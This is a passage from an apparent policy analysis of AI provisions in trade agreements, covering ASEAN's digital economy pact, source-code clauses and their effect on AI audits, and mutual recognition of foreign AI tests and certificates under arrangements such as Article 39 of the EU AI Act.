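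Only the signed text can settle the question. The Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞 reported in *東協11國簽署數位經濟框架協定DEFA，條文尚未公布* (2026) that ASEAN had not published it by 15 November. Singapore's trade ministry had expected the text to appear at the signing. The most important things to check in the text will be whether the AI clause uses "shall" or "shall endeavour", whether it defines a high-impact model, and whether any member can opt out.

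The ITU was probably wrong. Countries that are ready may start specific projects while others join later, according to Cepeda's *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (The Straits Times, 2026). Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said this would stop ASEAN from having to move at the speed of its slowest member. The early projects he mentioned were payments, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents. Letting countries join at different times is a sensible way to introduce digital payments, but it fits badly with a single set of AI safeguards that every member must adopt.

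ASEAN countries also differ greatly in how they govern AI. The OECD's *Transitioning ASEAN towards the AI era* found that six of the ten members it examined had an AI strategy at the end of 2025. Viet Nam had just adopted an AI law, inspired by the EU's AI Act, that sorts systems by risk. Singapore relied on voluntary frameworks, and Myanmar was in early discussions about a strategy. ASEAN's regional guide on AI governance is also voluntary. Negotiators would have had to agree on common safeguards for advanced models when most of their own countries had no binding rules on such models.

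Cepeda described the pact as ASEAN's first legally binding, standalone digital economy agreement. Being legally binding does not make every clause a firm duty. The pact will take effect in May 2027, 180 days after the signing.

### Why the counts and scores differ

Researchers disagree about how many trade agreements deal with AI because they count different things. A search for the words "artificial intelligence" would find the China–Mauritius and EU–Singapore agreements, but a count of articles devoted to AI would leave both out. A researcher who counts any rule that affects AI would include many treaties that never mention it, because most AI companies depend on cross-border data. Some digital agreements amend an older treaty, and researchers may count the pair as one agreement or two. Totals also depend on whether researchers include agreements that are signed but not yet in force.

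*Norm Entrepreneurship in Digital Trade* (Jones, Kira and Tavengerwei, 2024) compares 12 agreements concluded between March 2018 and January 2023. Three date from when the United States led the writing of digital trade rules, and nine came later. The paper sorts the clauses into 34 issues and codes each one by how firmly it binds governments. It calls a commitment soft if it is not binding, if it is so vague that governments can do almost as they like, or if no outside body can interpret or enforce it. By that definition, the AI article in DEPA is soft because its wording is vague, even though an arbitrator could hear a case about it.

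Jones and colleagues identify Singapore as the main innovator. The agreements in what they call the Singapore-led wave cover 14 issues missing from the American ones, including AI governance, digital identities and electronic invoicing. Most of the new commitments are soft. Jones and colleagues link this to the governments' aims: the United States wanted to open markets for its technology companies, which requires firm limits on other governments, while Singapore and its partners put more emphasis on cooperation between regulators and on compatible systems.

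The 12 agreements are not a typical sample, because Jones and colleagues chose treaties with extensive digital rules to study the newest ideas. By the end of 2022, 167 preferential trade agreements had some provision on digital trade, according to a database they cite, so agreements with an AI article were a small minority.

Khorana and Mahate selected their 16 agreements differently, starting with a database of free trade agreements in force since 2009 and keeping those they had identified as containing AI-related provisions. They then scored each agreement from 1 to 5 on structure, location and commitment in each of five areas, weighting all three equally. Structure and location describe how prominent a rule is in the treaty, and commitment describes how binding its wording is.

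The five areas are data privacy, cross-border data flows, open government data, the location of computing facilities, and domestic data infrastructure. These are reasonable choices for judging whether a foreign company can get the data and computing power to sell AI services. But the index has no category for safety tests, incident reports or dangerous capabilities, so a promise by two governments to test every powerful model together might not raise their agreement's score.

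A high score can mean that governments have less freedom to regulate AI, because the index counts limits on governments as well as duties to act. For example, a firm ban on requiring local data storage scores well for commitment, but it could stop a government from keeping sensitive training data in the country. A country with a high score may therefore have strong digital trade rules and no AI safety rules.

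The scoring method can also miss what matters in a dispute. Khorana and Mahate adapted it from earlier work on small businesses in trade agreements, which ranked a footnote as the least important place for a provision. But in the EU–Singapore agreement, the footnote on AI has more legal effect than the sentence about AI in the main text. A lawyer assessing whether a country could defend an AI rule would learn more from the exceptions than from the total score.

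### Has any government acted because of an AI clause?

It is hard to find a joint test or a change in national AI policy that happened because a trade clause required it. Countries that have signed such clauses cooperate a lot, but most of that cooperation did not come from the clauses.

The closest example of an AI clause leading to specific cooperation is from Australia and Singapore. Alongside their Digital Economy Agreement, they signed several memoranda of understanding, which are non-binding plans for officials, including one on AI. The AI memorandum set out a more specific programme for the cooperation promised in the treaty. But the governments agreed on the two documents as one package, so it is difficult to say that the treaty clause produced the memorandum.

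Singapore and the United States went further in aligning their frameworks without a digital economy agreement. In October 2023 they published a comparison of AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework, with the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A company that follows one can use the comparison to see which parts of the other it already meets. Article 8.2 of DEPA is meant to encourage this kind of practical alignment.

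Governments have also tested AI models together through the international network of AI safety institutes, which grew out of a series of AI safety summits and launched in 2024. Its founding members included Australia, Canada, the EU, Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom, several of which already had AI clauses in trade agreements with each other. Singapore's institute also made separate arrangements with its British and EU counterparts in November 2024, six months before the EU and Singapore signed their trade agreement.

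Some effects of these clauses would be hard to see from outside. A trade clause can help an official justify a meeting, a budget or a trip, and the resulting work may never mention the treaty. Governments that take AI governance seriously are also more likely to sign AI clauses, so cooperation between them would not prove that the clauses worked. Better evidence would be a treaty committee that set a work plan on AI and published the results, or a national framework that a government changed to meet a trade commitment.

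### Do soft clauses lead to stronger ones?

The best argument for soft clauses is that governments sometimes turn them into firm duties later, as they have with data. In their 2007 free trade agreement, the United States and Korea promised only to "endeavor to refrain" from unnecessary barriers to cross-border information flows. The 2016 Trans-Pacific Partnership, which the United States signed but later abandoned, said that each government "shall allow" such transfers for business, subject to exceptions. The soft version gave negotiators wording to improve and governments time to get used to the idea.

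AI clauses have started to spread in a similar way. Jones and colleagues found that the United Kingdom's later trade agreements used many of the ideas in Singapore's first two. Companies copy from the same treaties when they lobby. The EU-ASEAN Business Council (2025), an industry association of European multinationals, drew on DEPA and several other agreements in its suggestions for the ASEAN text. *ASEAN takes major step toward landmark digital economy pact* (Feingold and Pfister, 2025) reports that the World Economic Forum, an organisation funded largely by big companies, gave ASEAN's negotiators data from its business surveys. A clause that many governments have already signed is an easy starting point because it leaves officials less to argue about.

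Soft wording also suits a fast-changing subject. If Australia and Singapore had put a detailed AI test in their 2020 treaty, it would have been out of date within a few years. Cooperation clauses bring together regulators who might otherwise never meet, and a regulator who knows a foreign colleague can ask for help when a dangerous model appears. Poorer countries may benefit most, since they can learn from more experienced countries before they accept binding duties.

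Sceptics can point out that the governments that signed these clauses had often already done what they promised. Singapore had its AI framework in 2019, and Australia published AI ethics principles the same year, so neither had to change course in 2020 to comply with a clause about promoting such frameworks. Singapore could also present its approach as an international norm, which was useful because it wanted to become a digital hub.

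The history of data clauses is weak evidence that AI safety clauses will also become stricter. Data clauses became stricter because large technology companies wanted to move data freely and the US government took up their cause. Companies have much less reason to lobby for a treaty that makes them submit to safety tests. They might support common tests if these replaced many different national ones, but they would probably prefer tests that are easy to pass. Governments still accept firm digital commitments when a powerful partner demands them, as the reciprocal trade deals made by the United States since 2025 show, but no powerful partner has yet used a trade agreement to demand AI safety.

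Copying clauses from an earlier agreement can also preserve its weaknesses. The principles in DEPA date from before general-purpose AI models were widely used, and each new treaty that repeats them makes it easier to treat transparency and fairness as the whole of AI governance. A government may then claim to have dealt with AI in its trade policy without discussing dangerous capabilities.

The sceptics currently have the stronger case, at least on AI safety. The clauses have spread, but there is little sign that they have changed what governments require of AI developers. Signing them takes little effort and does little harm, so governments have no strong reason to stop. The clauses would be more useful with a named official on each side, a yearly work plan and a duty to publish what was done. Governments could add all three without agreeing on a safety standard.

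ASEAN has an early chance to try this. Analysts interviewed for China Daily's *ASEAN urged to gear up for a digital pact* (2026) said the real measure of the pact's success would be whether its members could respond to the risks of technologies such as AI. Officials are now writing plans to implement the pact, and Singapore, which has its own AI safety institute, will chair ASEAN in 2027. Singapore could offer to test AI models with any member that is ready, and the pact's flexible design would let the rest join later.

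## Do bans on demanding source code prevent AI audits?

Source-code clauses restrict when a government may demand to see a foreign program's code. They bind governments more firmly than most clauses on AI. Source code is the version of a program that people write, before a computer converts it into instructions it can run. A regulator may need to read some of it to audit an AI system for safety and compliance with the law. Older clauses can block part of an audit before the system is released. Some newer ones leave enough room for a government's own auditors, but less for independent ones.

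### Why companies wanted the clauses

Companies wanted protection against forced technology transfer, in which a government makes a foreign company hand over valuable technology in return for access to the country's market. Such demands can look like ordinary regulation. *Algorithms Off-limits?* (Irion, 2022) quotes an OECD study on complaints that officials used registration, certification and approval procedures to obtain commercial secrets they did not seem to need. Companies also worry about leaks, because a trade secret is valuable only while competitors don't know it, and even an honest regulator may store code carelessly.

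The clauses are an odd remedy for forced technology transfer, because the governments that sign them are mostly not the ones companies accuse of it. The EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States put the clause in agreements with each other, though companies don't accuse them of forcing transfers. Irion explains that they treat it as a "gold standard" that strengthens their position in later negotiations. China opposed such a clause in the WTO talks on electronic commerce. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, an agreement among 15 Asia-Pacific countries including China, does not have one.

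In a University of Oxford policy brief, *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy*, Jones, Collins and colleagues (2024) found little compelling evidence that the clauses give companies effective extra protection. Companies can sue under a country's trade-secret law, but they normally cannot invoke a trade treaty themselves. The clauses may still deter governments that have not yet tried to extract code, but this is hard to measure.

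### How the wording differs

The clause spread after negotiators put it in the Trans-Pacific Partnership of 2016. When the United States withdrew, the other 11 countries kept the clause in a successor treaty, the CPTPP, which the United Kingdom has since joined. Later agreements changed both the ban and its exceptions.

| Agreement | What the ban protects | Who may still demand code | When |
|---|---|---|---|
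| Trans-Pacific Partnership, Article 14.17 | Source code of mass-market software | The article names no regulator | No general exception for reading code, though a government may require changes to it |
| US–Mexico–Canada, Article 19.16 | Source code, and any algorithm expressed in it | Regulators and judicial authorities | For a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case |
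| EU–UK, Article 207 | Source code | Courts, tribunals, competition authorities and some regulators | In legal proceedings, in competition cases, or under laws on the public safety of users online |
| India–UK, Article 12.15 | Source code, and algorithms embedded in it | Public authorities | For investigations, inspections, enforcement actions and court cases |
| India–EU, Article 9.9 | Source code | Regulators, police, courts, tribunals and conformity assessment bodies | For inspections, investigations and legal proceedings, even as a condition of sale |

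The India–UK row is based on Kushe (2026), *How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance*. The India–UK agreement took effect on 15 July 2026, according to George and Kishore (2026), *Digital gaps to fill in trade pacts*. The India–EU row is based on *Chapter 9 Digital Trade* (2026), which India's Department of Commerce published in February, before lawyers made their final revisions and the agreement was signed.

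The EU–UK ban is broader than those in the other treaty texts, which forbid a government to demand code only as a condition for activities such as importing, selling or using the software. Article 207 of the EU–UK agreement has no such limit. It covers a demand made at any time and for any reason, so a regulator has to rely on the article's exceptions. A law that makes companies show code to obtain a certificate must satisfy the treaty's general exceptions, which work much like those in GATS.

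The India–EU exception is the broadest of the five. It lets authorities demand source code to enforce laws with legitimate public policy objectives. A footnote lists trustworthy AI as one of these objectives, as the EU–Singapore agreement also does. Another footnote extends the exception to private bodies that check compliance under powers delegated by the government, so an approved private laboratory could use it. Authorities must protect the code from unauthorised disclosure.

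### Are model weights source code?

Much of what a modern AI model does depends on its weights rather than on code that people wrote. Neither the agreements Irion compared nor the India–EU text defines source code, so a panel would interpret the term by its ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose.

Weights are probably not source code in the ordinary sense of the term. Programmers write source code in a programming language, and a computer must translate it before running it. Training produces weights as numbers, which another program reads as data. The EU's AI Act also treats the two separately. Article 74 refers to "source code", while an annex on certification refers to trained models and their "relevant parameters", a term that includes weights.

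A developer would have two good replies. According to the Oxford brief, computer scientists have no settled definition of source code, and a panel could reasonably extend the term to algorithms and even training data. The developer could also argue that the clause is meant to prevent forced technology transfer. Weights are often a company's most valuable secret, so a ban that left them out would protect the less valuable part of the product.

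The US–Mexico–Canada agreement adds algorithms to the clause, which helps the developer a little. It defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result". A model's weights help determine the steps it takes, but the clause protects only an algorithm expressed in source code, and developers normally store weights in separate files. The India–UK agreement states this limit more clearly in a footnote, which protects an algorithm inside source code but not the same algorithm in another form, such as technical documentation.

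### An audit before release

Suppose a foreign developer wants to sell a general-purpose model that can write and run programs. The regulator will not allow sales until the developer provides the code used to train the model, its weights, logs of the developer's own tests, and access for black-box tests. In a black-box test, examiners send the model prompts and judge its answers without seeing how it works inside.

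The training code is source code, so the EU–UK clause would block the regulator's request unless the regulator could use an exception. The US–Mexico–Canada clause is less clear. It forbids demanding a program's source code as a condition for selling "that software" or a product containing it. The developer sells the model but keeps the training program on its own computers, so the regulator could argue that the ban does not apply. That argument is stronger under the Trans-Pacific clause, which covers only mass-market software, because nobody sells the training program. The developer would answer that this interpretation lets a government take the company's most valuable code on a technicality.

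The regulator would find it harder to demand the code that runs the model and filters its answers, because that code is part of the product. The Trans-Pacific clause would block the demand if the product counts as mass-market software. Under the US–Mexico–Canada and India–UK clauses, the result depends on whether a check before release counts as an inspection. The India–EU clause would let the regulator demand both kinds of code if it needed them to enforce an AI safety law.

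None of the five clauses is likely to block the request for weights, although the developer could argue otherwise. Requesting the logs is safer for the regulator because they are records, not programs. Kushe criticises the India–EU agreement for not requiring companies to preserve logs, but India can require this by domestic law because the agreement's article on source code restricts only demands for code.

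The clauses are also unlikely to block black-box tests, because an examiner who sends prompts and receives answers through an AI system's interface does not see the code behind it, just as a person who uses a website does not receive the website's program. Irion argued in 2021, however, that a law requiring such tests would breach a source-code clause because the interfaces are themselves made of source code. That argument is more convincing if a law makes the developer disclose the interface's code or rewrite it to a government design.

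### An audit after an incident

Now suppose the regulator approved the model, and six months later a criminal used it to break into a hospital's computers. The regulator opens an investigation and makes the same four requests.

The US–Mexico–Canada, India–UK and India–EU clauses would all allow the regulator to demand the code, provided it protects the code from leaks. The US–Mexico–Canada and India–UK clauses also allow the regulator to make the developer preserve the code, which matters because developers change their systems often and the version that caused the harm may no longer be on sale.

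The EU–UK clause could be a bigger obstacle. Its exception for regulators covers laws on the public safety of users online, which would fit a chatbot that had harmed a customer. But the hospital in the example never used the model, so the regulator might need a court order or have to rely on the general exceptions. The Trans-Pacific clause has no exception for investigations, but a demand for evidence about a past incident is not obviously a condition of sale. It would look more like one if the regulator threatened to take the model off the market unless the developer handed over the code.

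Access to code after an incident can be decisive. Irion gives the example of Volkswagen's diesel cars, which were programmed to cheat on emissions tests. Academics in the United States helped investigators find the section of code responsible, but by then the cars had been polluting the air for years.

### Can a government require routine audits?

Irion is mainly concerned about laws that require every developer of a certain kind of system to submit to an audit, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. She interprets the exceptions for regulators and courts as covering individual cases, mostly after something has gone wrong, so a general law that requires code checks, certification or standard interfaces would breach the ban. The government would then have to prove that the law is justified under the general exceptions, with few agreed international standards on AI to support its case.

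The exceptions also cover only public bodies and bodies acting for them, so no specific exception would protect a law that opened code to independent researchers, journalists or consumer groups. Irion recommended in a 2021 study that the EU give up the clause while it clarified the effects, or else limit the clause to forced transfers for dishonest commercial purposes or exclude rules on algorithmic accountability from it.

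Supporters of the clauses reply that the existing exceptions are enough. An "inspection" or "examination" does not require suspicion of wrongdoing, as restaurant inspections show, so a regulator could examine each new model before release and call each examination a specific one. Governments can defend a broader law under the general exceptions, and Irion accepts that such a defence is more likely to succeed if the law is limited to high-risk systems. Many useful audits rely on tests, documents and logs rather than source code.

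The disagreement is about what "specific" means in the US–Mexico–Canada clause. The clause probably allows a regulator to demand the relevant code after testing a model and finding something worrying, because that request is specific even though the model is not yet on sale. It probably does not allow a law that makes every developer hand over code automatically, because if such a demand counted as specific, the word would mean almost nothing and the exception would cancel the ban.

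The industry's account partly supports Irion. In *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), CCIA, an association of technology companies that favours the clauses, describes similar wording in recent US agreements as stopping regulators from using licensing or certification to make companies disclose code. CCIA also stresses that regulators keep access for particular investigations. The companies and their critics therefore largely agree that this type of clause blocks routine demands for code, but disagree about whether that is good.

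Newer European wording deals with much of the problem. The Australia–EU agreement, as reproduced in the World Trade Institute's *Australia* (2026), lets regulators and conformity assessment bodies inspect code "at any time", including under laws against bias. But those laws must be consistent with the rest of the agreement, and a complainant could argue that they are not.

Kushe is more pessimistic about the India–EU agreement, arguing that both of its exceptions apply only after a case or investigation has begun. The text does not support this, because it explicitly allows authorities to demand code as a condition of sale and includes conformity assessment bodies, which normally check products before they reach the market. Kushe is right that the agreement, unlike the India–UK one, never mentions "algorithmic accountability", but its reference to trustworthy AI gives India a similar argument.

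Irion's criticism is therefore strongest against the older clauses, which still bind many countries. The more serious problem with the newer clauses is who may do the audit. Many AI safety institutes test models but have no power to regulate, so they may not count as regulatory bodies. Developers can still give these institutes access voluntarily, because the clauses only forbid governments from requiring it.

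### What the EU lets its own authorities demand

Article 74 of the EU's AI Act gives market surveillance authorities access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data used to train and test it, as far as their work requires. They may connect to a developer's systems remotely where appropriate. They can get access to source code only when other methods are not enough.

Under the EU's AI Act, when a high-risk system needs outside certification, the certifying body may ask for the trained model and its parameters if other checks have proved insufficient. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model through its interface or by examining its source code. Because EU law gives officials several ways to study a model before they ask for its code, a demand for the code is easier to defend as necessary in a trade dispute.

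These limits result partly from trade law. The Oxford brief, citing a 2023 report by the news service Euractiv, states that the EU narrowed its plans for access to code so that the AI Act would fit its trade commitments. This is the best evidence that source-code clauses have changed an AI law. The limits may reduce safety only slightly, since a sensible regulator would usually start with tests and documents anyway. But an authority facing an urgent danger could lose time proving that its other methods had failed.

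Kushe objects that the EU keeps these powers at home while its agreement with India restricts Indian regulators. But the ban and its exceptions apply equally to both sides, so India could adopt a law like Article 74 and use it to check European systems. Without such a law, the exception would be of little use to India, because it allows access only to enforce existing laws.

### The Oxford proposals

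The Oxford brief came out of a British parliamentary inquiry into digital trade. Its eight authors include Irion, so it is not an entirely independent check on her argument. They judged that auditors can be more thorough when they can see more of a system. Black-box tests are the least rigorous kind, and a weak audit can make people trust a dangerous system. Better audits may need access to the weights and other internal workings, along with information about how the system was built, including its code and data.

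Jones and colleagues prefer to remove source-code clauses. Governments would instead strengthen the trade-secret articles already in many agreements to forbid taking or using code in ways "contrary to honest commercial practices" and to state that regulation of AI is a legitimate use. Companies could then defend their secrets in court without waiting for a government to bring a trade case. The drawback, which Jones and colleagues acknowledge, is that this protection depends on foreign courts, and companies wanted a treaty clause partly because they did not trust some of those courts.

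If governments keep the clause, the brief recommends rewriting it in several ways:

- It should define source code narrowly and exclude interfaces, which would protect black-box tests.
- It should cover any compliance check done by or for a regulator, whatever kind of organisation does it.
- It should leave room for audits by companies, researchers, workers and consumers, and for disclosure in mediation as well as in court.
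- It should confirm that existing exceptions in copyright and trade-secret law still apply.
- It could include a broad exemption for AI regulation, modelled on the one the EU uses for personal data.

The narrow definition would be the easiest change to negotiate, and it would settle much of the argument about weights if it mentioned them by name. The broad exemption is riskier because a government that wanted to steal code could describe its demand as AI regulation, which is what companies originally feared. Negotiators could reduce that risk by keeping the duty to prevent leaks and by banning officials from passing code to local competitors.

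The brief also suggests using a planned review of the CPTPP to reopen its older clause. It warns that rules protecting companies' encryption methods could cause similar problems if developers encrypted their systems to avoid scrutiny.

### The American reversal and return

The United States had done more than any other country to spread source-code clauses, but in October 2023 it withdrew its support for them in the WTO talks on electronic commerce. It wanted to keep enough "policy space" to regulate AI and other digital technologies. New Zealand had also stopped negotiating source-code clauses, after a tribunal found that the one in the CPTPP did not adequately address Māori concerns about bias in algorithms.

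The EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, Australia and Singapore kept using the clauses with wider exceptions. In *Canada’s First Digital Trade Agreement*, Geist (2026) expects the unpublished Canada–EU text to follow the EU–Singapore model, which includes such a clause. He notes that the EU also signed a digital trade agreement with South Korea in June 2026.

The United States has since changed its position again. All ten of the reciprocal trade agreements it has concluded since 2025 contain a source-code clause, according to CCIA. The partners are Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Jordan, Malaysia and Taiwan. The clauses bind only the partner. Indonesia, for example, may not demand source code from American companies, but the United States has no matching duty.

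The new ban is also wider than the one in the US–Mexico–Canada agreement. It covers demands for access to "a particular technology, production process, source code, or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition for doing business. Weights and unpublished test logs could easily count as proprietary knowledge, but the exception for regulators mentions only source code and algorithms expressed in it. Read literally, the clause would let an Indonesian regulator investigating an incident demand an American developer's code but perhaps not its weights, which may be more useful. The regulator could argue that a request for evidence after an incident is not a condition for doing business.

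Malaysia negotiated the widest exceptions. It may demand access to software used in critical infrastructure, such as power grids, when necessary to keep the infrastructure working. It also excluded measures taken for prudential reasons from the ban, which would help a financial regulator examine a bank's AI system.

If one government believes the other has broken a commitment, the agreements let it act under its own law, after consultations if practicable. Under the Bangladesh agreement, the United States may restore its earlier tariffs. A partner could therefore face tariffs over an audit law it considers compatible with the clause, without a neutral panel ruling on the dispute first.

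### Has a dispute tested any of these clauses?

No trade panel is known to have ruled on a source-code clause. Neither Irion nor the Oxford brief cites a case, and their arguments rest on the treaty texts and general rules of interpretation. Nobody can be sure how a panel would classify model weights, or whether it would count a routine check before release as a specific inspection.

The lack of disputes does not prove that the clauses are harmless. Few governments have tried to make AI developers hand over code, and the EU adjusted its law before anyone could complain. If a government dropped a useful audit rule under pressure, there would also be no dispute on record.

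A regulator can avoid most of the risk by writing its audit law carefully. It can require black-box tests, documents and logs from every developer, and demand source code only when those leave a serious question unanswered. It can also read the code on the developer's premises, so that no copy leaves the building. The law should name weights separately from source code, so that a panel that blocked access to the code would have less reason to block access to the weights too.

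## Can governments accept each other's AI tests and certificates?

A regulator with the legal power to audit an AI system must still decide whether to run every test itself or accept some done abroad. Accepting foreign tests saves developers from repeating them in every country and lets governments share the few people who know how to test advanced models. But the regulator then depends on a laboratory it does not control. Governments have accepted foreign tests of boats, telephones and other products since the 1990s, with mixed results.

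### Three degrees of cooperation

Exchanging information is the easiest form of cooperation. Regulators tell each other about methods, draft rules and accidents, but each still makes its own decisions. They need to trust each other to report honestly and protect company secrets. A mistake does limited damage, because a regulator that doubts a foreign report can run its own test.

Under a mutual recognition agreement, each side accepts test results and certificates from approved laboratories in the other's territory. The laboratories test products against the importing country's rules, so neither side has to change its safety requirements. But each side must trust that the other's laboratories are competent and independent, and must trust the authority that supervises them.

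A government can also treat foreign rules as equivalent to its own, so that a product legal in one country is legal in the other. It must trust the other country to want about the same level of safety and to enforce its rules properly. *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* (Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans, 2016), a study for the OECD, found that this works as a general system in only two places, inside the EU and between Australia and New Zealand. Even Australia and New Zealand permanently exclude road vehicles, gas appliances and medical products, among other goods. If such close neighbours don't trust each other's rules on gas appliances, most countries are unlikely to treat each other's AI laws as equivalent soon.

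### The 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States

The EU and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement in 1998, after four years of negotiations. Business leaders on both sides had campaigned for it under the motto "one standard, one test, accepted everywhere". But under the text in the Trade Compliance Center's *Agreement on Mutual Recognition*, neither side has to accept the other's standards or technical regulations. The agreement covered six sectors, each with a trial period in which regulators were supposed to build confidence in each other.

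| Sector | Trial period | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications equipment | 2 years | Began working in December 2000 |
| Electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with each other) | 2 years | Began working in December 2000 |
| Recreational boats | 18 months | Worked from 2000 to 2006 |
| Electrical safety | 2 years | Never worked |
| Medical devices | 3 years | Defunct by 2003 |
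| Inspections of drug plants | 3 years | Restarted in 2017 and completed for human medicines in 2019 |

By 2016 only the first two annexes were working, and they covered about a fifth of the trade that negotiators had expected.

The annex on electrical safety failed because the regulators did not trust each other. The EU let manufacturers declare their own low-voltage products safe, while the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) required tests by laboratories it had approved. So American exporters could already sell in Europe fairly easily, but European exporters needed the agreement. OSHA rejected several European laboratories because their applications were incomplete or not in English. It also insisted on visiting laboratories itself, although the annex said it would rely on European authorities for that.

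The EU later asked OSHA to consider self-declaration, but OSHA refused and called its own system reliable and cost-effective, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA decides against using EU's electrical safety system*. Orgalim (2023), an association of European manufacturers, was still asking for an agreement on machinery and electrical equipment.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had similar doubts about drug-plant inspections. It wanted to examine each EU country's laws and practices before relying on that country's inspectors, and the three-year trial period ended without a result. The two sides kept cooperating through pilot projects and amended the annex in 2017. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026), the FDA recognised a first group of countries, including France, Italy and Spain, in November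 2017, and the last, Slovakia, on 11 July 2019. Recognition for veterinary medicines took until 29 May 2026, and the arrangement still excludes human vaccines.

The FDA needed five years to assess the 28 national systems, according to Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised*. Under the agreement, EU inspectors no longer repeat FDA inspections of American plants, and importers can skip a round of testing on human medicines made and checked in the United States. Either side may still inspect a plant in the other's territory at any time.

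Correia de Brito and colleagues point out that mutual recognition is easiest for lightly regulated products, which need it least because governments can let manufacturers declare their own compliance. Large exporters had also found a way around the problem by using a familiar laboratory at home that worked as a subcontractor for an approved one abroad. The agreement would have saved the most work on medicines and medical devices, where regulators were least willing to give up control.

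In 2004 the European Commission concluded that new agreements to accept another government's tests and certificates were not worth negotiating unless the two sides had first aligned their rules. It also concluded that political leaders could not guarantee the cooperation of independent agencies. That same year the EU and the United States made an agreement on marine equipment, which was fairly easy to conclude because both already followed the rules of the International Maritime Organization. Governments have no comparable agreed rules for advanced AI.

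### Canada's agreements with the EU

The European Community and Canada also made a mutual recognition agreement in the 1990s, covering the same six sectors. It had some of the same problems. For example, Canada wanted control over the European bodies that assessed medical devices. However, the annex on drug plants eventually worked.

The Canada–EU trade agreement, which began to apply provisionally in 2017, replaced this arrangement with a protocol on conformity assessment. The protocol relies on accreditation, in which a specialised body checks whether a laboratory is competent to do a certain kind of test. Once Canada has recognised a European accreditation body, that body can approve European laboratories to test products against Canadian rules, and the same works in reverse. The protocol covers products such as toys, machinery and electrical equipment, and was not written for AI models.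 Its design could still suit them, because governments would not need to inspect every foreign laboratory themselves.

It is hard to say how much repeated testing the protocol has prevented, because governments rarely publish figures on how companies use such agreements. Correia de Brito and colleagues found the same gap for mutual recognition in general. A company that already has a working subcontracting arrangement gains little from the protocol.

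The trade agreement also set up a Regulatory Cooperation Forum, which first met in December 2018. Its early work included the cybersecurity of connected devices, drug inspections and the exchange of warnings about dangerous consumer products. Either government can refuse to cooperate or withdraw, though it should be prepared to explain why. The forum is a sensible place for officials to compare AI tests, but it cannot make either government accept the other's results.

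### What the Trade and Technology Council did on AI

The EU and the United States set up their Trade and Technology Council in 2021, partly to repair relations after a dispute over steel and aluminium tariffs. Ministers and commissioners met six times. The council did little on AI beyond exchanging information.

The EU-US Trade and Technology Council's main plan for AI evaluation was the *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022). Officials from the European Commission and the US standards institute NIST presented it to companies and other groups. According to the Commission's summary of that event, *TTC Working Group 1* (2023), the two sides planned to agree on shared terms, exchange expert knowledge and keep assessing risks, and later to build a shared collection of metrics and testing tools. The summary also states that both sides would keep "full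 autonomy" and that the council would not produce standards.

The shared terms were the clearest result. The EU and the US published a first list in 2023 and a longer one at their sixth meeting, in Leuven in April 2024. *The Trade and Technology Council's sixth ministerial meeting* (2024), from AmCham EU, an association of American companies in Europe, lists the longer version among the meeting's achievements. Shared terms matter because two laboratories cannot compare their results on "robustness" if they mean different things by the word. At Leuven, the EU's AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute also agreed to start a dialogue on tools and benchmarks for evaluating AI models.

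Assessments of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council are mostly unenthusiastic. *The future of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council* (2025), published by the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation, reports that the council is widely seen as having made only limited progress. Wójtowicz (2025), in *Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump*, reaches a similar judgement but lists a roadmap among the council's successes. The council never got as far as recognising a test result, though it had not promised to do so.

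No seventh ministerial meeting is known to have taken place since the US administration changed in January 2025. *Lessons from the TTC for Europe's Foreign Economic Policy*, from the French think tank Institut Montaigne, found no credible signs that the US was open to this kind of coordination. In June 2025 the US government renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety". The roadmap and glossary are still public for anyone to use, but without the council nobody has a clear duty to update them. European and American testers can still meet through the international network of AI safety institutes, which does not depend on the council.

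### A foreign laboratory under Article 39

The EU's AI Act already has a legal basis for accepting certificates from abroad. Some high-risk AI systems must be checked before they go on sale by a notified body, which is often a private company and must be approved by an EU country. Under the European Commission's *Article 39*, a body in a non-EU country may do the same work if the EU has an agreement with that country and the body meets the Act's requirements or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. The article has applied since August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 39*. A recital, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39*, links it to the EU's commitments under the TBT Agreement.

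Suppose a Canadian company makes software that helps museums search recorded security footage for a known face. The company wants to sell it in the EU, and a laboratory in Montreal wants to certify it. They would need to go through these steps:

1. **Agreement.** Canada and the EU agree to recognise each other's assessments under the AI Act. Without this, the EU cannot authorise the laboratory, however good it is.
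2. **Accreditation.** A Canadian accreditation body checks the laboratory's staff and methods. A laboratory inside the EU would send its certificate to a national authority, under an article reproduced by ai-act-law.eu. Article 39 doesn't say who authorises a foreign laboratory, so the agreement would have to.
3. **Authorisation.** The laboratory shows that it meets the conditions in the European Commission's *Article 31*. It must be independent of the software company and its competitors, and it cannot sell them consultancy. It also needs liability insurance, secure handling of confidential information, and permanent staff who understand this type of AI. One condition is that the body be established under the law of an EU country, which a Canadian laboratory cannot meet, so it would have to rely on the wording about an equivalent level.
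4. **Assessment.** The laboratory examines the company's quality management system and technical documents. It applies EU law, even if Canadian law is stricter or more lenient.
5. **Certificate.** The laboratory issues a certificate, which lasts up to four years for this type of system. The company then declares that its software complies, adds the CE mark and registers it in an EU database. European authorities can still investigate the software later.

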